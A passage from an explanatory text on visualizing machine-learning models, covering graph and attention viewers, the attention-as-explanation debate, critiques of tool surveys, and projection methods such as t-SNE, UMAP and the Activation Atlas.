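A dataflow graph describes how a model computes, and it looks the same before and after training, so a reader can't use it to find out why the model mistook five dogs for cats. Showing only the computation limits the tool but also makes it easier to trust, because a reader can check any link in the graph against the program.

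*Model Explorer* (Li and Jin, 2024) describes Google's later tool for the same job. The tool computes the layout of a layer only when the user opens that layer, and it can draw tens of thousands of nodes smoothly. It can also colour each node by a number the user supplies. In one case, engineers stored a model's weights less precisely to fit it on a phone, then coloured each operation by the error this introduced. The colours showed that the loss of quality began near the bottom of the graph.

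### From overview to detail

The usual advice for designing such interactions comes from *The Eyes Have It* (Shneiderman, 1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." Shneiderman, who later co-wrote the book that introduced the reference model, had rediscovered this "mantra" in ten projects, and the paper repeats it once for each.

The graph visualizer closely follows the sequence of overview, zoom and filter, then details on demand. The collapsed diagram is the overview. The user can zoom in on one part, and a small map in the corner shows where that part is. The user can also filter the diagram by moving unwanted nodes to the side. Clicking a node opens a card that lists its inputs, outputs and other properties.

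The user actions in the mantra don't correspond one-to-one with the pipeline stages they change. Enlarging the picture is a view transformation, but it doesn't show what is inside a closed box. To see that, the user has to expand the box, which adds rows to the tables of nodes and links that the tool draws.

Shneiderman called the mantra only a starting point and added three more tasks: relating items to each other, keeping a history of actions, and extracting a subset of the data. Relating items is the basis of linked views, in which a selection in one view also changes another. In FilmFinder, a user who clicked on the director in a film's details could filter the plot to show only that director's films. In TensorBoard, clicking a name in the card selects that node in the diagram and moves the diagram if the node is out of view. Selecting the saving operation also highlights its icons throughout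 the diagram, which shows which parts of the model the program saves.

Linked views need only a small addition to the pipeline. The tables behind the views must use the same identifier for each item, and the tool must store the current selection where every view can use it. For a model, the linked tables often describe different kinds of things. *ActiVis* (2017) presents a tool for Facebook's engineers that shows the model's graph in one panel and individual inputs and their activations in others. Users can find an interesting layer in the graph and then examine its activations. A confusion matrix could be linked to photographs in the same way, so that clicking the cell for missed dogs would bring up the five photographs.

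### What an attention viewer draws

Attention viewers show part of what happens inside a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each one. Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that do this independently.

For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query of token i is compared with the key of every token j that it can draw on, and the results become weights:

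αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d).

Here qᵢ · kⱼ multiplies the query and key element by element and adds up the products, and d is the length of the lists. The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights for token i add up to 1. If the scaled scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then uses the weights to mix the values:

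outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ.

The weights from one head form a square table, with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it. A designer can draw the table as a matrix with one coloured cell for each weight, or write the text in two columns and join the tokens with lines, with thicker lines for larger weights. Lines make it easy to follow one word to its source, but in a long text they cross and cover each other. A matrix has no crossings, but the reader has to trace each cell back to two words at the edges.

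*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced BertViz, an open-source tool that draws attention weights as lines between tokens. BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so a single input produces 384 attention patterns, or 38,400 weights for a text of ten tokens. BertViz starts with a grid of thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head, and the user can click a thumbnail to enlarge it. In another view, the user can select a single token or show only the links from one sentence to another. The most detailed view shows the individual numbers in the queries and keys and how they combine to produce each weight.

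Vig used the tool to look for gender bias in OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", one attention head linked "She" strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor". The model's continuation also treated the nurse as a woman. This head is a possible source of the bias, but the visualization did not show that removing it would change the model's output.

The 384 thumbnails give an overview of the heads for only one sentence, and a head may behave differently on the next. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the AI company Anthropic that begins with a scatterplot in which each point is a head, positioned by measures calculated over a large collection of text. The user picks a head, browses the passages where it is most active, and points at a token to see where the head attends. One head turned out to perform three unrelated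 functions: it linked the two pieces of a year such as 1776, joined the parts of long words, and measured the width of lines. Researchers had previously studied it only for line width.

### Does attention explain the output?

Attention weights are exact numbers from the model's computation, so a matrix that reproduces them easily meets Mackinlay's criteria. But readers usually want to know which words were responsible for the output, and the weights alone don't show this. Suppose the values of the three tokens in the example are 0.1, 2 and 1. The first token has 67% of the attention but supplies only about 10% of the head's output, because its value is small. The second has 24% of the attention and supplies about three-quarters of the output.

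*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started a long dispute about whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace studied LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, with one attention layer on top. They argued that if attention explained the predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention pattern should change the prediction.

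Attention weights did not reliably agree with gradients, and changing the weights did not reliably change the prediction. The rank correlation between attention and gradients, where 1 means the same order, averaged 0.37 for film reviews and was about 0.1 for newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. The researchers also searched for alternative weights that left the prediction unchanged. In one negative review, the model's attention was on the word "waste", but the model gave the review the same score when the attention was moved to words such as "was".

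Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the second argument. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights from outside, separately for each review, whereas a real model computes them with parts trained together with the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a prediction can have more than one explanation. Attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so an alternative explanation does not refute it.

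They then trained complete models to make the usual predictions with unusual attention weights. This worked, but the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the weights carried useful information, they used them in a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the unusual weights. On one set of hospital records, however, the unusual weights did as well as the originals.

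The experiment shows that attention often picks out informative words. It is weaker evidence about how the original model used those words, because it measures how useful they are to a different network. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that on two news data sets, models with equal attention to every word performed almost as well as normal ones, so attention can hardly explain much about how models work on those data sets.

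Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed much better with gradients in a simpler model that processes each word separately than in an LSTM. The simpler model's correlation was about 0.65 on film reviews. One possible reason is that an LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words before applying attention, so the position labelled "was" may also carry information about "waste".

Most of this early dispute concerned models with one attention layer, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) observed, while transformers have many. The dispute continues. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side, and *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) notes that people still widely use attention for debugging despite the doubts. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends attention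 as a partial explanation of how a model predicts which laws apply to a court case, and tests this by removing the sentences with the most attention and checking how the predictions change.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tried to predict how much a language model's answer would change if part of its source text were missing. Predictions based on a plain average of attention over all the heads could be quite inaccurate. A weighted sum, with each head's weight learned from examples, did about as well as methods that repeatedly remove parts of each new text and rerun the model. Attention therefore contains a good deal of information about how the source text influences the answer, but a visualization tool that averages the heads can lose it.

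Changing attention may also have little effect on a model's behaviour. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased small language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%. Two models behaved no differently, a third showed signs of getting worse, and the effects on a fourth roughly cancelled out. They confirmed the increase in attention only over short distances but tested behaviour over longer ones, which makes the result less certain.

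Most attention pictures leave out the values, which the attention weights multiply to produce the output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that read both images and text, in which a few image tokens receive a large share of the attention. In one group of models, these tokens took 29–77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3–16% of the size of the output, and removing their contribution hardly changed the output's direction. In some layers of Google's Gemma 4, tokens of the same kind supplied most of the output, yet the two cases could look alike in an attention matrix.

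A designer can use the ordinary visualization pipeline to add information that attention weights leave out. *Contribution Weights* (2026) draws two matrices for each head, one showing attention and the other showing what each token contributes to the output. The second matrix quantifies the same head differently and needs no new kind of chart.

Neither matrix shows why a head attends to a particular token. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, say that "we lack tools" for this, and propose splitting queries and keys into parts that people can interpret. HeadVis addresses the same problem by breaking each weight into learned features. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had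 copied information about Zambia to the position of the "a", and that the later head was responding to a country that didn't fit. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The original matrix showed the weight correctly, but the label "a" didn't show that the position held information about Zambia.

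## What do surveys show about existing tools?

Most of the tools described so far come from large technology companies and are better known than the average research prototype, so they may not be typical. Several groups of researchers have surveyed a wider range of published tools by collecting papers, sorting them into categories (called coding) and counting the papers in each category.

### Mostly outputs, in mostly ordinary charts

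Wu and colleagues, who proposed the model listeners, applied their framework to papers from IEEE VIS, the main conference for visualization research. They started with 1,052 papers, which came from VAST, the conference's visual analytics branch, for 2010–2020 and from the whole conference for 2021–2024. They kept the 514 whose title, abstract or keywords contained "model", "learning", "analytics" or "analysis". They then used two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and ChatGPT-5.1, to classify these papers from their titles and abstracts, and kept the 136 that both classified as being about visualizing models.

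The researchers coded the figures in 46 of these papers by hand. DeepSeek-V3.2 coded the other 90 papers, using the hand-coded figures as examples and choosing at most three figures from each paper. It found no relevant figure in eight papers, so the final collection had 331 figures from 128 papers. Each figure has labels for the evidence it shows, its data type, its chart type and its purpose.

| Label | Most common values | Share of the 128 papers |
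|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the model | Outputs | 93.8% |
| | Input data | 58.6% |
| Type of data | Nominal | 78.9% |
| | Multi-dimensional quantitative | 72.7% |
| Type of chart | Statistical chart | 68.8% |
| Purpose | Performance evaluation | 69.5% |

The shares overlap because a paper can have several figures and a figure can have several labels. Multi-dimensional quantitative data means a table with several columns of numbers, such as the error rates of ten models on five tests. A bar chart of those error rates would be a typical figure in this collection.

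Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the papers fit their framework and that, once a tool has turned the model into data, the remaining steps mostly follow the classical pipeline. However, almost any figure would have fitted the framework, because the lists of data types, chart types and purposes each included "other".

A larger survey, *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren, 2023), found a similar mix of charts. It covers 542 visualization techniques that might increase people's trust in machine learning, sorted by hand into 119 categories. Most of the techniques came from visualization conferences, although the search also included machine learning conferences. About 54% of the techniques used scatterplots, 45% bar charts, 32% histograms, 27% heat maps and 24% node-link diagrams. Nearly all were two-dimensional and used colour.

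About 92% of the techniques displayed computed values, and 50% displayed data mapped directly to the screen, so at least 42% did both. For example, a tool does both when it shows a photograph beside a heat map of attribution scores. A computed value may be as simple as an average, so the 92% figure doesn't measure how many tools depend on contestable choices, such as the baseline for Shapley values.

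### Rarer but more cited

Wu and colleagues also estimated how influential each kind of paper was. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so they divided each paper's citations by its age in years, counting the year of publication as one:

wᵢ = citationsᵢ / (2026 − yearᵢ + 1).

A 2017 paper with 200 citations has a weight of 200/10 = 20, and so does a 2023 paper with 80 citations. Wu and colleagues then used these weights to recalculate each category's share. Papers that showed a model's structure, or the activations produced by particular inputs, made up a larger share of the total weight than of the number of papers. Wu and colleagues conclude that work on the mechanisms inside models is less common but more influential.

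A few famous papers could produce this result on their own. If one paper in ten shows activations and has a weight of 9, while the other nine have a weight of 1 each, the category contains 10% of the papers but 50% of the weight. Each paper's full weight also counts toward every label it has, so a paper cited for its bar charts of accuracy raises the score for activations if it shows those too. The weighting corrects for age only roughly, because papers don't gain citations at a steady rate.

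### What each survey leaves out

La Rosa and colleagues surveyed interactive systems for explaining deep neural networks. They narrowed 196 papers down to 67 systems, with at least two team members reading each paper. Of these, 40 used attribution and 22 showed learned features. La Rosa and colleagues excluded systems that only measured or presented performance, so performance evaluation, the most common purpose in Wu and colleagues' collection, hardly appears in their survey. The two surveys therefore don't show which purpose is more common among model tools in general.

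Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning*, cast a much wider net. They divided 259 papers by the stage of work at which people use the technique:

- 37 papers were about preparing the data or choosing input features before building a model.
- 78 were about understanding, diagnosing or steering a model while building it.
- 144 were about using the output of a finished model to understand data.

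Tools in the last group, which has more than half of the papers, generally don't show how the model works, because their users want to know about the data. Themescapes, the early map of news stories, worked similarly. The model in such tools is part of the data transformation, so the classical pipeline describes them without additions. Whether the pipeline needs changing is mainly a question about the other tools, whose users want to examine the model itself.

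Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, had trouble finding categories that separated the tools. They selected 143 papers published between 2016 and 2022 from six visualization conferences and journals, and first tried to sort the tools by whether they showed a model's inputs, intermediate data or outputs. Almost all of the tools showed both inputs and outputs, partly because the survey excluded papers that dealt only with a model's architecture. The only useful distinction left was whether a tool also showed the model's intermediate data. Wang and colleagues next tried sorting by chart type, but gave that up because the same charts appear in every kind of data analysis.

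This failure suggests that visual mapping works much the same way in model tools as in other visualizations, and that counting charts is a poor way to find out what is different about these tools.

Wang and colleagues settled on six tasks: presenting, exploring, assessing, comparing, generating and improving data. They single out generating data as very specific to machine learning. With Google's What-If Tool, for example, a user can raise the capital gains in one person's record and see whether the model's prediction changes. DeepVID generates a series of images that change gradually from a handwritten 4 to a handwritten 9, which helps the user find where a classifier switches its answer. Few papers generate data. Among those on images and similar data, 31 assessed a model's performance, while only five generated new examples by altering existing ones directly.

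### Are new designs really rare?

Wu and colleagues report that, unlike ordinary data visualizations, the model tools in their collection seldom introduce new visual designs, seldom show change over time, and focus on inputs and outputs more than on the overall process.

Wu and colleagues explain the lack of new designs by saying that models are already hard to understand and an unfamiliar chart would make things worse. This is plausible, but their coding can't show how rare new designs are, because no label records whether a design is new. A new kind of chart would most likely be labeled "other". That was the chart type in 276 of the 1,000 label combinations they drew from the 331 figures, more than node-link diagrams (103) and heat maps (94) combined. The software also used "other" when it could not match a label to the list or resolve a conflict between parts of a figure, so the category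 mixes new designs with coding problems.

La Rosa and colleagues found many more new designs. Most of the 67 systems they surveyed included a custom visualization, usually in a central role. The most complex and novel visualizations were for models that use attention, especially transformers, because they have to show attention weights across many layers. One of these tools, Attention Flows, compares two transformers by drawing each layer as a ring. Small rectangles beside each word represent the attention heads. A rectangle is orange if both models attend to the word equally, and purple or turquoise if one of them attends to it more.

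Tools for learned features also had many custom designs, often elaborate versions of the Sankey diagram, in which the width of a band shows an amount. But every tool for attribution on images used ordinary heat maps.

Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as new. La Rosa and colleagues count an elaborate Sankey diagram as a custom design, but Wu and colleagues could have put it under their existing label for Sankey diagrams. The rest may come from which tools each survey included. La Rosa and colleagues excluded tools that show only a list of error rates, which designers have little reason to invent a chart for. The attention patterns of hundreds of heads are much harder to fit into a standard chart.

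The two surveys agree more closely on the reason for caution. La Rosa and colleagues noticed that tools for learned features rarely combined a new calculation with a new kind of picture. They suggest that designers may not have wanted to make users learn both at once.

### Change over time and the overall process

Wu and colleagues attribute the shortage of displays that show how a model changes to the extra work of measuring the model repeatedly. La Rosa and colleagues found the same gap among tools for learned features. Almost all of them started from a fully trained network, and only a couple let the user watch the features develop.

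The survey by Yuan and colleagues doesn't necessarily contradict this, although its largest category, with 101 papers, is about "dynamic data". In that category the data change, but the model may stay the same. For example, a tool that shows how news topics rise and fall over a year can use a single model with fixed weights. Wu and colleagues looked for changes in the model itself, such as its weights after each round of training. The closest category in Yuan and colleagues' survey is model diagnosis, which covers tools for finding errors in the training process and has only 19 papers.

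The claim about the overall process is harder to check, because Wu and colleagues use "process" for both the analyst's work and how the model functions. On the analyst's work, La Rosa and colleagues found that 37 of the 67 systems only let users look through existing results. Another 20 let them change the model's inputs, and 10 let them change something inside the model, such as its attention weights. Only six systems supported both exploration and hypothesis testing.

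Some tools try to show how a whole model works. CNN2DT builds a decision tree that imitates an image classifier and links its branches to patterns that the network's units detect. In one example, different units responded to different parts of a car, and the user could follow how the tree combined such patterns to classify a photograph. The tree only approximates the network, so this kind of overview, like an attribution score, may not be faithful to the network.

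### How reliable are the counts?

The four keywords probably excluded few relevant papers, since "model" is so common in abstracts. The screening by language models is a bigger concern. To test the screening, Wu and colleagues labelled 68 papers by hand, 35 as relevant and 33 as irrelevant. Their results table for the two-model rule lists 31 relevant papers kept and 2 missed, with 2 irrelevant papers kept and 33 rejected. These add up to 33 relevant and 35 irrelevant papers, the reverse of the stated split.

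The figure of 2 missed papers must be wrong. In the same table, ChatGPT-5.1 alone missed 4 relevant papers, and a rule that requires both models to agree must miss at least as many. The totals add up if the rule missed 4 papers and rejected 31, but then it does no better than ChatGPT-5.1 alone. The reported precision of 0.939 would not change, because 31 of the 33 papers kept were relevant in either case.

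There is another problem with the sample of 68 papers. Wu and colleagues say they chose these papers at random, and just over half were relevant. At that rate, about 265 of the 514 candidates would be relevant, but the screening found only 136. The test's miss rate of 4 in 35 is far too low to explain the gap. Either the sample was not random, or the screening missed far more papers than the test suggests.

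The next step was to pick out the relevant figures. In a test on the hand-coded papers, DeepSeek-V3.2 found 73 of 105. When a paper had more than three relevant figures, the software prioritized those showing an overview, performance or a mechanism. Reserving a place for performance figures may have raised the share of papers that appear to be about performance evaluation.

Wu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels with the F1 score, which combines wrong labels and missed labels in one number:

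F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missed).

For data types, the model assigned 101 correct labels and 27 wrong ones, and missed 43, for a score of 202/272 = 0.743. It scored 0.808 for purposes, 0.848 for the evidence from the model, and 0.753 for chart types, where it mislabeled 18 of 73 figures, or about one in four. With errors of this size, the finding that most papers show outputs (93.8%) is fairly safe, but the exact share of statistical charts is unreliable.

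The 1,000 label combinations are less reliable than the shares of papers, because figures with more labels are counted more often. A figure that shows only outputs, as one type of data in one type of chart for one purpose, produces one combination. With the same chart type and purpose, a figure that shows inputs, outputs and activations as two types of data produces 3 × 2 = 6. So 527 of the 1,000 combinations start from outputs, but this doesn't mean that 53% of figures show outputs.

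The trends are the weakest results. Wu and colleagues report that work on mechanisms became more common after 2017 but has dropped in recent years. Both could be true, but the collection has only 11 to 16 papers for each year after 2016, so a single paper changes a year's percentage by 6 to 9 points. The source of the papers also changed in 2021, from the conference's visual analytics branch to the whole conference, which could have caused a drop by itself.

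The survey of trust shows no such decline up to 2023. Its first version, *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2020) by Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, found that 45 of 198 techniques (23%) dealt with the model stage rather than the input or output. The share rose to 29% in the 2023 update.

Classifying papers by hand has weaknesses too. One author classified 75% of the papers in the 2020 survey, which makes the categories more consistent but repeats any misjudgement that author made. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their decisions were subjective, for example when a paper mainly compared models but also made a small improvement to one.

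The most recent survey had more checks on its coding. In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) coded 184 IEEE VIS papers from 2016–2025 in 24 categories. Six people did the coding, and pairs who independently coded the same 41 papers agreed 94% of the time. Simple agreement can look high when most labels are rare, because two coders also agree whenever neither uses a label. Xing and colleagues did not record chart names because these are not standardised and tools often combine several charts. They instead recorded broader properties, such as whether a tool used common statistical charts or more advanced ones, and which visual channels carried the data.

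Choosing papers mainly from visualization conferences also limits what the surveys can show. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues point out that experts from other fields invented most of the well-known visual explanation methods. La Rosa and colleagues also searched machine learning conferences and preprints, but most authors in their collection still came from visual analytics. La Rosa and colleagues found a median delay of four years between the first publication of a type of network and a visualization system for it, though the delay for transformers was two years. Surveys that end in 2022, 2023 or 2024 are therefore likely to miss much of the work on the newest models.

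### Why a common design may not be a good one

The number of tools that use a type of chart shows how often designers chose it, not whether readers can do their task with it. Suppose 70 tools use bar charts and 14 of them (20%) help readers find a fault in a model, while 10 tools use radial charts and 5 of them (50%) help. Even this comparison would be unfair if the tools with radial charts had easier faults to find. A proper test would give similar readers the same model and question, and change only the chart.

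About 36% of the 542 techniques in the 2023 survey had no evaluation by users, down from 51% of 200 techniques in 2020. The improvement is probably larger than it looks, because the 542 techniques appear to include the original 200. If so, 94 of the 342 newer techniques, or 27%, had no evaluation. But "evaluation" here can mean comments from an expert during development. Only 27 of the 542 techniques, about 5%, had a comparative evaluation.

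Among the 67 systems for deep networks, five had a user study with quantitative results. Another 24 had only a usage scenario, in which the authors work through an example themselves. A usage scenario can show that a tool can reveal something, but the authors already know how the tool works and often what there is to find.

Designers also have reasons for choosing a chart that have little to do with the reader's task. Bar charts are available in every charting library, and reviewers already know how to read them. Statistical charts may also be common because performance scores are the easiest data to get from a model. If most tools display error rates, most will have charts that suit error rates, but the popularity of those charts is not evidence about the best way to show attention or activations.

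Paper counts also don't show how many people use these tools. Google's TensorBoard counts the same in a survey as a prototype that nobody outside its laboratory has tried. La Rosa and colleagues found neither source code nor a demonstration for 42 of the 67 systems, so other people would have had to rebuild those tools from the papers to use them.

Chart names also don't show how the displayed values were calculated. If a survey records only "matrix" for the cats-and-dogs example, readers don't know whether the colours stand for counts or row percentages, so they can't distinguish a helpful version from an unhelpful one.

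The same applies to calculations that take more knowledge to understand. *Model Literacy* (2026) argues that readers may need to know how a model works before they can interpret a chart of its output correctly. If they misread the chart, evaluators may blame the colours or the layout when the problem is that readers misunderstood the quantity shown. The scatterplot is an example. It is the most common chart in the 2023 survey, which puts ordinary scatterplots and projections in one category. In an ordinary scatterplot, each axis is a column of the table, such as age or income. The axes of a projection usually have no such meaning, although the two charts can look exactly alike.

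## What changes when the data have many dimensions?

Tools for machine learning models often use projections because a layer's activations form a very wide table, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. If 10,000 photographs pass through a layer of 512 units, the table has 10,000 rows and 512 columns. A scatterplot can show two columns at a time, but there are 130,816 pairs, and recognisable features are seldom confined to one or two units. A projection instead gives each row a position on the page that depends on all 512 columns.

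In the pipeline, computing these positions is a data transformation, as it was for the news stories in Themescapes. The visual mapping only draws a dot at each position, so nearly all the difficult choices are made before that step.

### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and uses the two as the axes of a plot. Each axis is a weighted sum of the original columns. The earliest such plot that de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues found for their 2025 review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, dates from 1960 and shows the shells of 48 turtles.

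PCA also measures how much of the variance, a measure of spread, its axes account for. For 23,800 cells from mouse brains, the first two axes accounted for 49% of the variance. De Bodt and colleagues also used a language model to turn each of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into a row of 768 numbers. For these rows, the first two axes accounted for less than 7%, and the plot was blurry.

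t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, keeps track of neighbours instead of overall spread. For each point i, it turns the distances to the other points into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²).

Here ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between rows i and j, and the sum covers every point except i. If the other points are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from i, and σᵢ is 1, the exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, so the nearest point gets most of the probability.

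The user sets a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count, and the program finds the σᵢ that produces it for each point. (In the example it is about 1.7.) Points in crowded regions get a small σᵢ and points in sparse regions get a large one, so the plot loses most of the information about density. The program then averages the probabilities in the two directions, with n as the number of points:

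pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n.

The points on the page, y₁ to yₙ, have probabilities of their own, from a formula that falls off more slowly with distance:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹.

The program moves the points to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

mismatch = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

Drawing two close neighbours far apart adds a large penalty, because pᵢⱼ is large and qᵢⱼ is small. The penalty for drawing distant points close together is much smaller, because pᵢⱼ is almost zero. The program stops when no small movement of the points reduces the total penalty, so a different starting layout can lead to a different final picture.

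UMAP, from 2018, links each point to its nearest neighbours (15 by default), then pulls linked points together while pushing points in general apart. According to de Bodt and colleagues, it differs from t-SNE mainly in its stronger pull, which makes clusters tighter. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, both methods produced clear clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics.

### Why some distortion is unavoidable

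Three points can all be the same distance apart on a page, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A fourth point at that distance from the other three has to sit above the page, at the top of a pyramid. The most evenly spaced arrangement of four points on the page is a square, whose diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides. n equidistant points need n − 1 dimensions, so 1,000 points need 999.

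No flat picture of these four points is expressive by Mackinlay's standard, because every arrangement shows differences in distance that are not in the data. Real high-dimensional data can pose a similar problem, since the distances between points are often nearly equal. Multidimensional scaling, which preserves distances as closely as possible, gave an even less useful picture of the Wikipedia paragraphs than PCA did.

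t-SNE and UMAP avoid this problem by giving up most distances, and the results can be misleading in other ways. De Bodt and colleagues projected the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations. They warn that a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. The picture then makes the populations look more separate than they are.

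### How t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, asked what a reader can deduce about the data from a t-SNE plot. They measured the separation of clusters with the silhouette score. For a point whose average distance is a to its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The score is close to 1 for tight clusters that are far apart and close to 0 for clusters that are barely separated. If points are 1 apart within clusters and 4 apart between them, the score is 3/4 = 0.75.

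Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to √101 ≈ 10.05 and √116 ≈ 10.77, and the score falls to 0.07. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE produces the same picture because the extra 100 multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator of the formula for p(j|i) by the same factor, which cancels out.

Bergam and colleagues used this property to prove that every data set with clusters has "impostors", which are other data sets with exactly the same possible final t-SNE layouts. An impostor's average silhouette score can be any fraction of the original's, however small. They built an impostor for a well-known set of 2,638 blood cells. The two plots were nearly indistinguishable, although the impostor's clusters were far less separate.

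The plot therefore fails Wu and Chang's test for the question "how separate are the clusters?"

The impostor keeps the order of each point's neighbours, so the plot still correctly shows which points are closest to which. Giving each point its own column, with the value 7.07 for that point and 0 for all the others, adds 100 to every squared distance. Such columns behave like noise, which analysts usually want to remove, so ignoring the constant can even be an advantage. Earlier theoretical work had shown that if the data have well-separated, compact clusters, t-SNE will draw them. The new theorems concern whether clusters in the picture imply clusters in the data.

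Bergam and colleagues also proved that almost identical data can produce completely different plots. They changed the distances between 200 equidistant points by no more than about 1% and obtained strikingly different plots. They chose the changes deliberately, so the result does not show how often this happens.

A single extra row can also make clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. In one experiment, 400 points formed two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE drew two clear clusters. The researchers then added a point at the average of all the others. In so many dimensions, the centre is closer to most points than they are to each other, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point, and t-SNE no longer showed the clusters. The PCA plot still showed both groups. An analyst could cause this by accident, for example by adding the average activation to the table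 as a reference. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, but several could change its clusters considerably.

t-SNE also hides outliers. It gives every point neighbours, so it draws even a very remote point near others. Bergam and colleagues proved that for large data sets, the gap between an outlier and the rest of a finished t-SNE plot can't be more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary ones.

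Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, nevertheless list finding outliers among the tasks that suit t-SNE and UMAP, citing a study in which people found outliers best with those methods. The two results are compatible if the study's outliers were separate from a cluster but not extremely far from it. In that case, an isolated dot in a t-SNE plot may be worth investigating, but a plot without any is weak evidence that the data have no outliers.

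### The Activation Atlas

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known map of a network's activations, the Activation Atlas. The atlas shows a layer of InceptionV1, a Google image classifier, as a large mosaic of small synthetic pictures. Animal heads are in one corner, followed down the side by fur, legs, ground and water.

The network computes activations for many overlapping patches of each photograph, so a million photographs would produce hundreds of millions of rows. Carter and colleagues reduced these rows in four steps.

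| Step | What happens | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Take one random patch, away from the edges, from each of a million training photographs, giving a million rows of about 512 numbers | The rest of each photograph, and anything the network could respond to that these photographs don't contain |
| Projection | Use UMAP to give each row a position on a plane | Most distances, and how units combine to form each activation |
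| Averaging | Lay a grid over the plane and average the original rows in each cell | Differences between the rows in a cell |
| Synthesis | Generate an image that excites the network in the direction of the average | The numbers themselves, including most of the information about how strong the activation was |

The makers can also scale each picture by the number of rows it represents and label it with the class it most supports. Sampling is the least worrying step, because Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 rows were often enough.

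The order of projection and averaging matters more when the data have many dimensions. UMAP determines which rows share a cell, so a cell can combine rows that are close on the page but far apart in 512 dimensions. For example, the average of (4, 0) and (0, 4) is (2, 2), which may be unlike anything the network produces for a real photograph, but the image synthesized from it would still look like a single concept.

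Carter and colleagues tried grouping the rows by clustering, including k-means, which keeps each group's average close to real activations. They judged the resulting images worse and harder to interpret than the grid's, and the grid also made it possible to zoom. These are good reasons to use a grid for a map that people will browse, but they concern the atlas's readability, and the judgement of the images was subjective.

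In some versions, zooming in divides the grid more finely. The program then calculates new averages, so the reader sees different synthetic images instead of larger copies of the old ones. Zooming is therefore a data transformation, much like changing the width of the bars in a histogram, even though it feels like a view transformation. A coarse grid can hide a rare feature by averaging it with more common ones.

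Readers can easily infer more from the map than it shows. One curved path through the fruit region seems to run from a few large fruits to many small ones, and another among the people seems to run from one person to a crowd. Carter and colleagues drew these paths on the finished map, and they note that nobody knows whether the paths are smooth in the original space. Readers also can't compare positions between maps. The same feature can appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers, and comparing the atlases of two slightly different models side by side reveals little.

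### What quality measures can repair

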